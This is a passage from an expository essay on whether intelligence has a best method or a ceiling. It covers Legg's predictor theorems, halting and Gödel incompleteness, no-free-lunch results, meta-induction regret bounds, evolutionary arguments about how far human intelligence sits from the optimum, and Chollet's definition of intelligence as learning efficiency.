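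Legg also proved that a predictor of about this size is enough. It runs all programs of up to 10,000 bits side by side and bases its predictions on one that agrees with the data. Some of these programs stall and never print another digit, so Legg builds into the predictor the number that will keep going. Without this number, the predictor might wait for ever. No general procedure can calculate it, and watching the sequence doesn't reveal it.

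The sequences that cause the trouble are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, except perhaps near the beginning. The limit for the hundredth digit is about 10³⁰ steps. Perhaps no pattern in nature exceeds this limit, in which case a single short program could in principle learn every computable pattern we will ever meet.

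But that program is far too slow to use. To predict the digit after the hundredth, it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps. The diagonal argument still applies in full to predictors that must answer in a reasonable time, because reversing a predictor's answer takes hardly any longer than computing it. For example, Laplace's rule fails on a sequence that a pocket calculator could produce. The lack of a best method therefore matters most for reasoners with limited time, which includes all real reasoners.

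Legg's other theorem shows that any given set of axioms has a complexity limit, above which we can't prove that a particular program learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. Suppose we search through every proof from the axioms until we find one showing that a particular program learns all sequences with a K of up to a million. The search program is short, because it contains only the axioms, some instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, it would print the predictor, so the search program would be a short description of it. But any such predictor has a K of about a million, so the search must fail. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines, the limit is around 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence of text.

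Genewein, Legg and colleagues describe the endpoint of machine intelligence as theoretically well understood, which is fair for the incomputable ideal. But Legg's theorem implies that engineers will have to rely mainly on experiment for the strongest computable predictors. The theorem doesn't limit how good these predictors can be, and a test can still show that one is better than another on the problems we care about.

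### Halting and incompleteness

Legg modelled this proof on Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. As *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* explains, Chaitin showed that a fixed sound theory can prove that a specific string's K exceeds a given number only up to some limit. If the theory could do so beyond that limit, a short program could search for such a proof and print the string, which would give the string a short description and contradict the proof. Gödel's original theorem, from 1931, is easier to explain through Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run for ever.

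Suppose such a halting tester existed. We could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program as input and runs the tester to check whether that program would halt if given its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the tester's answer is yes, and halts if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester is wrong in this case, so no tester can be right about every program.

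Like Putnam's proof, this one uses a method's own answers to construct a case that the method gets wrong. The proof has a limit that people often overlook. Ord and Kieu point out in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A more powerful type of machine, if one could exist, might decide halting for every ordinary program without contradiction, but it would then be unable to decide halting for machines of its own type.

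Gödel's theorem follows from the halting result. Suppose a system of axioms proves only true statements, and a program can list its proofs. If the system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it never does, then a program could decide halting by searching the list for one proof or the other. Since no program can decide halting in general, some program must run forever without the system being able to prove it. If we add this fact as a new axiom, the same argument applies to the new system and gives another such program. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind, meaning one that never contradicts itself, cannot prove its own consistency.

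Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, apply these results to learning from evidence. Science uses arithmetic, so an inductive logic should assign probabilities to statements that include it. The best-known proposal gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so a formula that defined its probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. The proposal's probabilities are therefore not even definable in arithmetic, let alone computable. Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true. Arithmetic can define these new probabilities, but no program can compute them.

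There are also abstract problems whose learnability depends on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* warns against confusing this dependence with Gödel's theorem, which applies to a whole class of theories. The problems involve infinite sets, so they have little bearing on learners with finite data.

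### Adding the claim that one's own system is sound

A mathematician who trusts a system of axioms presumably also believes that it is consistent, although the system can't prove this. Turing asked how far someone could get by using this belief repeatedly. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he started with an ordinary system and added the statement that it is consistent. This gives a stronger system, and we can then add the statement that the new system is consistent, and so on. We can also pool the axioms of every finite stage to make stage ω (omega), the first infinite stage. Adding the statement that this system is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and the process continues from there. Mathematicians count these stages with numbers called ordinals.

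So no sound computable system of axioms is the strongest, just as no whole number is the largest. Turing also proved a result that seems much better. For any true statement that a computer could check case by case, such as "no even number has property P", where a program can test each number for P, some version of stage ω + 1 proves the statement.

The difficulty lies in the words "some version", because stage ω has infinitely many axioms and many different programs can list them. Turing's proof uses a peculiar program that tests the even numbers in order and adds the next finite stage as long as none of them has property P. If it finds one that does, it instead adds the claim that the system it is listing is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system that has its own consistency as an axiom is inconsistent, so if stage ω is consistent, no even number has property P. Stage ω + 1 has the axiom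 that stage ω is consistent, so it proves the statement.

We learn nothing from this proof, because to know that the program lists the right axioms, we would first have to know that it never finds an even number with property P, which is the statement we wanted to prove. Turing recognised that choosing the program takes what he called intuition, and that his method had not removed the need for it.

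Solomon Feferman extended the construction in 1962 by replacing consistency with a stronger claim of soundness. The new claim is that if the system proves a property for each number separately, then the property holds for all numbers. Every truth of arithmetic then appears at some stage, provided that one chooses the right programs to list the axioms. Feferman and Clifford Spector showed in the same year that with a poor choice, some truths may never appear, however far one continues. No program can make the right choices in every case, because the whole process would then be a single computable system and Gödel's theorem would apply to it.

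A mathematician can therefore always extend a system that they rightly trust, but after the early stages they must judge which extension is safe each time, and the theory doesn't supply that judgement. A better mathematician might judge more reliably than we do and continue through more extensions, and the theory sets no point at which this has to stop.

### No free lunch

These arguments are about what a method does in particular cases, while the no-free-lunch theorems are about how it does on average. They show that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. David Wolpert proved one for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready proved another for optimisation, the search for the best of many options, in 1997.

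There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Two of them begin with 1, 1, and one of these ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess about the third digit is right for one and wrong for the other. At every step, whatever the earlier digits were, a guess is likewise right for half the remaining sequences. Averaged over all eight sequences, every predictor therefore gets exactly half the digits right, even one that always predicts the opposite of what past patterns suggest.

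Wolpert applies this to science in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He imagines two scientists who choose from the same set of learning methods. One always uses the method with the best record, and the other always uses the one with the worst. Before we assume anything about the world, the theorem gives us no reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis.

The usual reply is that the average covers worlds unlike ours. Fewer than one in a thousand of all sequences of 1,000 binary digits can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Nearly all the rest look like coin tosses, on which every method already reaches the ceiling of 50 per cent. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that our world is massively structured, and that denying the relevance of this structure implies that general intelligence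 is futile, which contradicts experience. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that the machine learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

This reply succeeds against anyone who uses the theorems to argue that humans have no room for improvement. The same reasoning would show that humans learn no better than someone guessing by coin flip, which nobody believes. The reply works less well against Putnam's argument, because his contrary sequences are all computable and can be as simple as 1, 0, 1, 0.

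*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) says a more general lesson still holds despite the reply. People have to decide which structure to expect, and any procedure for deciding makes assumptions of its own. David Hume made the basic point in the eighteenth century. We expect the future to resemble the past, but past success can't justify that expectation unless we already assume it. Sterkenburg likewise calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method relies on assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Even a method that is excellent for our world is excellent partly because of what our world is like.

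### Combining the available methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has the strongest result on the other side. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends meta-induction, the practice of predicting by combining other people's methods according to how well they have done so far. Sterkenburg notes that it builds on results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. These results require no assumptions about the world and hold for every sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows exactly how the combination works.

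Suppose that m methods each predict a number between 0 and 1 in every round. A method's loss in a round is the distance between its prediction and the outcome. In one standard version, every method starts with the same weight, and each loss then shrinks a method's weight by a factor of e^(−η × loss), where η (eta) is a fixed number that controls how fast the weights respond. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the individual ones. Regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the method which turns out to be best. It can never exceed

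(ln m) ÷ η + (η × n) ÷ 8

after n rounds. The (ln m) ÷ η part is the cost of not knowing at the start which method is best. The other part is the cost of reacting to short-term luck, and it grows if the weights respond too quickly. The best compromise makes the two equal, and dividing by n then gives

average regret ≤ √(ln m ÷ 2n)

For 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, ln m is about 6.9 and η is about 0.074. Each part of the bound is about 93, so the combination loses at most about 186 more than the best method over the whole run, or about 0.019 per round on average, where the worst possible loss in a round is 1. With a million methods, the average would rise only to about 0.026. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, a modified version can be used, but its bound on the extra loss is about twice as large.

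Schurz uses the result to answer Hume. We can't prove that induction will succeed, but we can prove that meta-induction will do almost as well in the long run as any method we have access to. Since ordinary scientific induction has the best record so far, following meta-induction means relying on it for now. But the result requires graded predictions. Suppose the available methods are "always 0" and "always 1", and the combination must predict either 0 or 1. An opponent can make it wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while the better of the two methods is wrong in at most 5,000. A combination that can answer 0.5 avoids this problem.

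The guarantee is consistent with Putnam's result because it compares the combination only with the methods in the pool. If the 1,000 methods are computable, so is their combination, and Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which the combination loses at least 0.5 in every round. By Schurz's bound, even the best method in the pool must then lose at least about 0.48 per round over 10,000 rounds. A predictor that gets this sequence right exists, but it is outside the pool, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

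Adding that predictor to the pool would fix the problem and barely raise the bound, but the enlarged pool has a new combination, which fails on a new sequence. The pool can even be infinite. Sterkenburg gives a guarantee for that case, with loss measured in bits, so a prediction of one half loses one bit. If a method starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the combination's total loss will never exceed that method's by more than ten bits, however long the sequence. No program can list exactly the computable predictors, and a combination of them all is not computable. Solomonoff induction escapes the argument because it is not computable either. Every pool that a computer can handle has a combination nearly as good as the pool's best member, and some computable method outside the pool will beat that combination on some sequence.

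## The evolutionary argument that humans are first, not best

If a computer could reproduce human reasoning, some other method would beat human reasoning at some problem. That result does not establish whether the difference could be large on problems people care about. The usual argument that it could be large starts from how humans evolved. In *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, we fill that role because we got there first, not because we are the species best suited to it.

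Humans are unlikely to be near the maximum possible intelligence if three premises are true. First, civilisation appeared soon, in evolutionary time, after some species became able to build one. Second, evolution mostly works in small steps, so the first species intelligent enough for civilisation probably had little more than the minimum intelligence required. Third, natural selection favoured good reasoning only where it led to more surviving children, and it worked under tight limits on the energy a brain could use and the size of a baby's head. People make the same argument about scientific method, which is far younger than the human brain.

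The premises about timing and small steps would place humans just above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but that minimum might be close to the maximum. Similarly, the first child in a class to master tic-tac-toe has only just reached perfect play, but nobody will ever play better. The argument therefore also needs reasons, based on what selection favoured and what biology allows, to think that much better brains are possible.

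### How long civilisation took

The oldest known fossils usually assigned to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. The time between those fossils and the start of farming is long by historical standards, but it is less than 5 per cent of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

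Brains had time to improve before farming began, because even a mutation with a weak advantage could spread. According to *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), a mutation that increases its carriers' fitness (roughly, their number of surviving offspring) by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. That is 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, and mutations with a stronger advantage could have spread much faster. In the 480 or so generations since farming began, a mutation with the 0.1 per cent advantage would have gone from 0.01 per cent of the population to about 0.016 per cent. In the 16 generations of modern science it would hardly have spread at all, so our brains have had little time to adapt to laboratory work.

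The delay before farming was probably due to climate, although it could also mean that humans were barely capable of farming and that a cleverer species might have started sooner. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming separately, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age, even though their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. It is unlikely that each group evolved the necessary intelligence at nearly the same time, so their common ancestors probably had it already, and farming began once the climate became warmer and steadier. In that case, humans were clever enough to farm long before anyone did. They may be some way above the minimum intelligence farming requires, but tens of thousands of years is a short time for evolution to transform a brain.

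### Why no smarter species exists

The absence of a smarter species on Earth is poor evidence that humans are near a limit on intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suggest in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that the first technological species prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, which they say include those of all the other hominids, and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool user. A species in this position will usually find no equals on its planet, even if equals could evolve quite easily.

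Shulman and Bostrom also point out that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Intelligence has therefore increased along several lines of descent, though only one has reached the human level.

Their main concern is a bias in this kind of evidence. Every species that wonders about its origins lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether most planets with life produce intelligence or only one in 10^1000 does. Our existence therefore doesn't show that evolution can reach human intelligence by a smooth series of small improvements. If it took an extraordinarily lucky jump, we have less reason to think that the first species over the threshold would be only just over it, because such a jump could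 end anywhere above it. The intelligence of octopuses and crows makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to brains like theirs required such a jump. We can't check the step from their level of intelligence to ours in the same way, because it has happened only once.

### Individual brains or shared learning

Human success may depend less on individual intelligence than the argument assumes. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 2011 that humans spread across the world because they learn from one another and so accumulate small improvements over many generations. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), Levy uses this idea of cumulative culture to question how much power extra intelligence would bring.

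His examples are intelligent, well-equipped explorers who lacked local knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped two British ships under Sir John Franklin at King William Island in the Arctic. Everyone on the expedition died, although it was Franklin's fourth in the Arctic and the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. About fifty years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia copied the local Aboriginal people by grinding the seeds of the nardoo plant and mixing the powder with water, but didn't know to roast the seed cases first. The food filled their stomachs but depleted their vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

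Levy adds that people often follow a useful practice without knowing why it works, and that children copy others even when they could do better by thinking. In 1993 Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello showed children and chimpanzees how to use a rake to pull sweets within reach. The researchers held the rake with its teeth down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, but the children tended to copy the demonstration. Levy concludes that human problem-solving ability, apart from culture, is not much more impressive than that of a gorilla or a baboon.

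If he is right, this supports the view that human reasoning is far from the maximum. Our cities and theories took thousands of years of shared effort, so we greatly overestimate what one brain can do if we judge by them. But it also weakens the link between intelligence and power, because a much better reasoner with no culture to draw on might achieve less than we would expect.

How far it weakens the link is open to dispute. The explorers' deaths show that small groups of frightened people could not work out in a few years what others had learned over many generations. A much better reasoner might have learned faster. Culture also requires the right kind of brain, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have picked up very little human culture. In the most advanced work, people with the same training and journals differ greatly in what they achieve, so individual ability must matter. Levy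 himself grants that machines could acquire culture as well as intelligence. He also thinks it unlikely that humans have the best possible dispositions for sharing knowledge. For example, it might be possible to improve how people choose which innovations to copy.

He does give a good reason for caution about what counts as a defect. People look for evidence that supports their own ideas, which is a fault in someone working alone. In a group with varied opinions it can be useful, because everyone defends their own hypothesis and attacks the others, so every hypothesis is examined thoroughly. A community of perfectly even-handed thinkers might examine fewer ideas. Some mental shortcuts are also unavoidable, however fast a mind works. The choice of where to have dinner could depend on the price, the weather, the day of the week and endless other considerations, and any mind would have to ignore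 most of them.

### What selection favoured

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008, Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky argues that humans adapted to chasing deer, spearing them and then arguing cleverly for a larger share of the meat. He suspects the arguing used most of the brainpower. He compares Einstein doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely of jelly. As evidence of the brain's poor design, he points out that multiplying two three-digit numbers in one's head takes full concentration and trillions of firing synapses (connections between brain cells), while a pocket calculator does it with a few thousand transistors.

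The arithmetic example is fair but narrow. Our ancestors never needed to multiply three-digit numbers, and brains easily do things that engineers found much harder to build into machines than arithmetic, such as walking over rough ground. The example does show that a brain can be far below its potential at a task that natural selection ignored, and most of science consists of such tasks.

Selection may also have limited intelligence even where it was useful. Shulman and Bostrom list some of its drawbacks, including higher energy use and a longer childhood. An animal in a dangerous environment gets little benefit from being able to learn, because it is likely to die young. Much of selection also acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as defences against parasites that were themselves evolving.

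In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) describe how energy and childbirth limited brain size. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. A baby's head must also fit through the birth canal, and walking upright has restricted the canal's size. Babies could be born with smaller heads and grow more after birth, but they would then be helpless for longer, which was very risky for our ancestors.

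### How close neurons are to their limits

Selection also had to work with neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. Douglas Fox describes their limits in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, so signals have to travel further along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. As brains grow, wiring also takes up a larger share of their volume, which leaves a smaller share for the parts that compute.

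Primates avoid some of this because most of their neurons barely grow as the brain gets larger. Fox says humans have about 100 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain. A rodent with that many neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain if its neurons grew with brain size as they do in other rodents.

Electrical noise limits how much smaller neurons can become. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny valves that sometimes open by accident because of heat. Using many channels at once reduces the effect of these accidents, but a thinner axon has room for fewer channels. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Laughlin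 concludes that axons in the human cortex are close to the physical limit.

The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Fox that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation. If they evolved these circuits separately, there may be little room to improve on them. But the animals may have inherited the beginnings of this arrangement from a common ancestor and been unable to abandon it. Another neurobiologist, Heinrich Reichert, says evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, like someone building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

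The calculation about noise is the best evidence that human brains are near any limit. But it shows a limit on how thin axons can be, not on how many neurons a brain can have or how well it can use them. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects each further improvement to require more resources and bring less benefit. Limits on neurons also don't apply to computers, which have their own physical limits.

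### When evolved trade-offs can be beaten

A brain may also be unable to improve at one thing without getting worse at another. For example, a person can pay too much attention to one task. Suppose a forager picks 45 per cent of the berries on a bush in one minute, 83 per cent in three minutes and 97 per cent in six, and the next bush is five minutes' walk away. Including the walk, a forager who leaves after one minute harvests about 7.5 per cent of a bush per minute. Leaving after three minutes gives 10.4 per cent, which is close to the best possible, and leaving after six gives only 8.8 per cent. A drug that made people persist for twice as long would increase the harvest of a forager who leaves after one minute but reduce that of one who leaves after three.

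Drugs that act on attention sometimes show this pattern. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only in participants with lower IQs. Memory may also have an optimum. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii found faces hard to remember because he noticed every change of expression.

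Such cases suggest we should be suspicious of any easy improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg turn this suspicion into a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would make people better, why have we not already evolved that way? They think a proposal passes if its answer is one of three kinds.

Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. A resting adult uses about 1,600 kilocalories a day, about 320 of them in the brain. Doubling the brain's size would use roughly another 320, ignoring the extra wiring. Needing that much more food could have killed a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but today a sandwich can supply it. Caesarean sections have also relaxed the limit on the size of a baby's head. In their later paper, Bostrom and colleagues add that our ancestors needed to keep watching for predators and enemies, while an office worker needs to concentrate on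 a text for hours.

Another possible answer is that evolution could not produce the change. It could not have made silicon chips, for instance. It can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a slightly smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may keep it from disappearing. An engineer can make several changes at once and avoid the harmful stages in between.

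The remaining answer is that we want something different from what selection favoured. Someone might gladly accept a talent for mathematics that led them to have fewer children, even though selection would remove it.

Some proposals do not pass. For example, Bostrom and Sandberg are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

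The test counters the claim that evolution must already have made our brains as good as possible. Even if evolution had balanced every trade-off perfectly on the savannah, it would have produced the best brain for raising children there on a limited diet, which is not the same as the best brain for reasoning. It is harder to say how much better a brain could be. Bostrom and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability in humans, so size accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in ability. Enlarging everyone's brain might therefore achieve much less than we would expect from the extra calories.

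### What exceptional people show

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with a mouse near the left end, then a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" with Einstein right beside him, and a long empty stretch to the right. He puts the two people close together because all human brains have the same parts, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from any of them. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between people looks large because we normally compare people only with one another. He admits that his idea of the far right, with its planet-sized brains, comes from science fiction, and that fiction is not evidence.

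The diagram shows how similar two brains are in design, but a small difference in design can have a large effect on what a mind can do. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), an article in Nautilus by the physicist Stephen Hsu, begins with the Nobel laureate Lev Landau's ranking of theoretical physicists, in which each class had ten times the impact of the next. Landau put Heisenberg, Bohr and Dirac in class 1 and Einstein at 0.5. He placed himself at 2.5 and later at 2. On this scale, Einstein had about 30 times the impact of Landau at his best. But differences in impact exaggerate differences in ability, because the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit even if others were close behind.

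Exceptional people show that most of us are below what human biology allows. Einstein's brain had the same kind of neurons as everyone else's and a similar energy supply, so neither can explain why other people are worse at physics. Hsu tried to use genetics to answer a separate question, whether a human brain could be much better than Einstein's.

### Hsu's estimate

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that most genetic differences in intelligence are additive, meaning that each genetic variant raises or lowers ability by a fixed amount regardless of the person's other variants. If only a few variants mattered, each would have a large effect, perhaps 15 IQ points. Researchers had found none with an effect of even one point, so he concludes in his Nautilus article that there must be thousands of variants, perhaps 10,000, with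 a wide margin of error.

As a simplified calculation, suppose that each of 10,000 variants has the same effect, and that a person has a one-half chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person then has 5,000 favourable versions, with a standard deviation of 50. The luckiest of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would have about 5,335. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, which is 100 standard deviations. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, Hsu also estimates "very roughly" 100 standard deviations, or an IQ of over 1,000.

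Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean and ridicules the idea of turning every gene up like a knob. The objection to the number is correct, because IQ only ranks people against one another. But Hsu claims in Nautilus that a person with every gene turned up this way would far exceed the ability of anyone who has ever lived, and that claim doesn't depend on the number.

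Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in intelligence is genetic. According to *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality*, family studies put the share at 50 to 80 per cent, while studies that compare the DNA of unrelated people usually find about 30 per cent. Part of the reason may be that the DNA tests miss rare variants. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* gives a typical older estimate of 60 per cent for adults. All these figures apply only to the range of environments studied. The dispute has a limited effect on Hsu's estimate because the genetic standard deviation is the observed one multiplied by the square root of the genetic share. 100 genetic standard deviations equal 89 observed ones if the share is 80 per cent, and 55 if it is 30 per cent.

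The assumption that effects simply add up matters far more. The evidence for it comes from people who are nearly all within three or four standard deviations of the average. A short piece of almost any curve looks straight, so a good fit over that range is weak evidence of what happens at 100 standard deviations. By 2005, selective breeding had produced meat chickens more than four times as heavy at eight weeks as those of the 1950s, but fast-growing birds are prone to leg and heart trouble. Variants that improve thinking may also have harmful side effects. Bostrom and colleagues describe a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of diarrhoea in childhood. A person with every variant that favours intelligence would also have all the side effects, and might not survive.

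In a later Nautilus article (2015), Hsu suggests that humans may already be running into the genetic limits of intelligence, and quotes Noam Chomsky's remark that something like this has happened in physics and mathematics. This is consistent with Hsu's estimate, because people alive today may be reaching the limit of the gene combinations that chance has produced, while combinations nobody has ever had could do better.

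### Better designs and fewer faults

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, warns against inferring much from the differences between people. She disputes the argument that, since the slowest and sharpest humans have nearly identical brains, a machine that reaches the human range will pass through it almost at once. She imagines rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. Someone building a vehicle at home might expect to overtake the fastest car soon after catching the slowest. But the slow cars may be slow because they have broken fuel tanks, which take an afternoon to mend, while designing a rocket car from nothing could take two centuries.

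The cleverest humans may likewise have the same design as everyone else, with fewer harmful mutations. These mutations keep appearing and selection keeps removing them, so people would differ in intelligence whether better designs were easy or impossible to find. Grace thinks the possibility that mutations explain most of the differences is too likely to ignore, but doesn't claim that they do.

Hsu's estimate would also be lower if the variants that affect intelligence were mostly harmful mutations. Selection keeps such mutations rare, so most people already have the good version of most genes. Suppose again that 10,000 variants matter equally, but that a person has a 1 per cent chance of carrying the harmful version of each. People would then carry 100 harmful versions on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. Someone with none would be only 10 standard deviations above the average,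 instead of 100, but would still have a better set of genes than anyone who has ever lived. Both figures describe the best version of the existing human design, so they don't show how intelligent a different kind of mind could be.

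## The argument that humans are already close to the optimum

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that better brains would bring little improvement, even if evolution left room for them. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post from April 2026 or earlier in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio compares the skill a learner gains with the information it needs to gain it. Chollet likens raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, since more polishing hardly changes a ball that is already nearly spherical.

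According to Towell, Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to its upper bound. Machines will have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet treats these as separate from intelligence and says people can get most of the same benefits from external tools.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because engineers can buy it. They can build the answers into a machine, or give it unlimited practice. A program that stores a good move for nearly every situation in a video game will play that game well and be useless at any other. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the practice.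 The formula, slightly simplified in its notation, is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

θ (theta) is the score at which a learner counts as having solved the task, and ω (omega) is the value we place on reaching that score. C is a course of training, and p(C) is the probability that the learner gets that course. The sign Σ means a sum over the courses that bring the learner up to the required score, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time gets less credit.

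The other three quantities compare the learner's information with the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the learner has at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information that training offers the learner at each step, summed over all steps and divided by the program's length. GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that would still be missing given both the learner's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

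Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. In training, the point 0.15 is labelled "true" and −0.75 is labelled "false". The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the test point right. It needs the extra length to be prepared for something new.

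For example, suppose the shortest solution to a task has 1,000 bits, a learner starts with 400 of them, and GD is 0.5. P is then 0.4. If the learner absorbs the other 600 bits the first time it sees them, E is 0.6 and the fraction is 0.5 ÷ 1.0, or 0.5. If it has to see each bit three times to learn it, E is 1.8 and the fraction falls to 0.5 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.23. A machine that starts with the whole solution has a GD of 0, so it gets no credit for this task, however well it performs.

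### A maximum does not put humans near it

The same example shows why the ratio has a maximum. A learner that ends up with all the information in the solution must have got it from its priors or its experience, so P + E is at least 1. GD is at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1. This argument is rough because a learner might succeed with a program other than the shortest one. But Chollet seems right that no learner can extract more from its information than the information contains.

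Even if intelligence has a maximum, humans may be far below it, just as sprinters are far below the speed of light. A learner that needs 10 examples where the best possible learner needs 5 is within a factor of two of the optimum, but one that needs 10,000 where the best possible learner needs 50 is worse than the optimum by a factor of 200.

People can be in either position, depending on the pattern. Suppose a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, in that order. If an ideal reasoner starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against this pattern, the odds are even after 10 tosses, as with the two-headed coin, and about 32 to 1 in favour after 15. A person who is convinced by then, after five repetitions, has little room to improve.

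Suppose the first ten digits of a string of 0s and 1s are arbitrary, and each later digit is 1 if exactly one of the digits three and ten places before it is 1, and 0 otherwise. Unless the first ten digits are all 0, the string doesn't repeat for 1,023 places, and to most people it looks like coin tosses. Suppose also that the ideal reasoner starts with odds of a billion to one against this rule, or about 30 bits. The first ten digits provide no evidence and each later one provides one bit, so the odds are even after about 40 digits and 1,000 to 1 in favour after about 50, whereas a person could look at 10,000 digits without learning anything about the rule.

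Engineers who know about such strings have a standard method that recovers the rule from 20 digits. This is fewer than the ideal reasoner needs, because the engineers assume the right type of rule from the start. Here people close the gap with better knowledge rather than better brains, which supports Chollet's point about external tools. But somebody had to invent the method, and a scientist facing unexplained measurements doesn't know in advance which type of rule to assume.

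Even halving the number of examples a learner needs can matter when evidence is scarce. If only six examples exist, a learner that needs five will succeed and one that needs ten will fail. A doctor who could recognise a new disease after five cases instead of ten might stop an outbreak that would otherwise spread. Whether an improvement is marginal therefore depends on how much evidence is available as well as how close the learner already is to the optimum.

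Chollet was more cautious in the 2019 paper than in the later post. He wrote that there was "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound", and that machines might generalise better than people or handle a wider range of tasks. He also distinguished a learner's efficiency from its potential, the highest skill it can reach on a task with the best possible training. A learner could make excellent use of every example and still stop improving far below the best possible performance. The formula also leaves out time, energy and computation, though he says they could be added.

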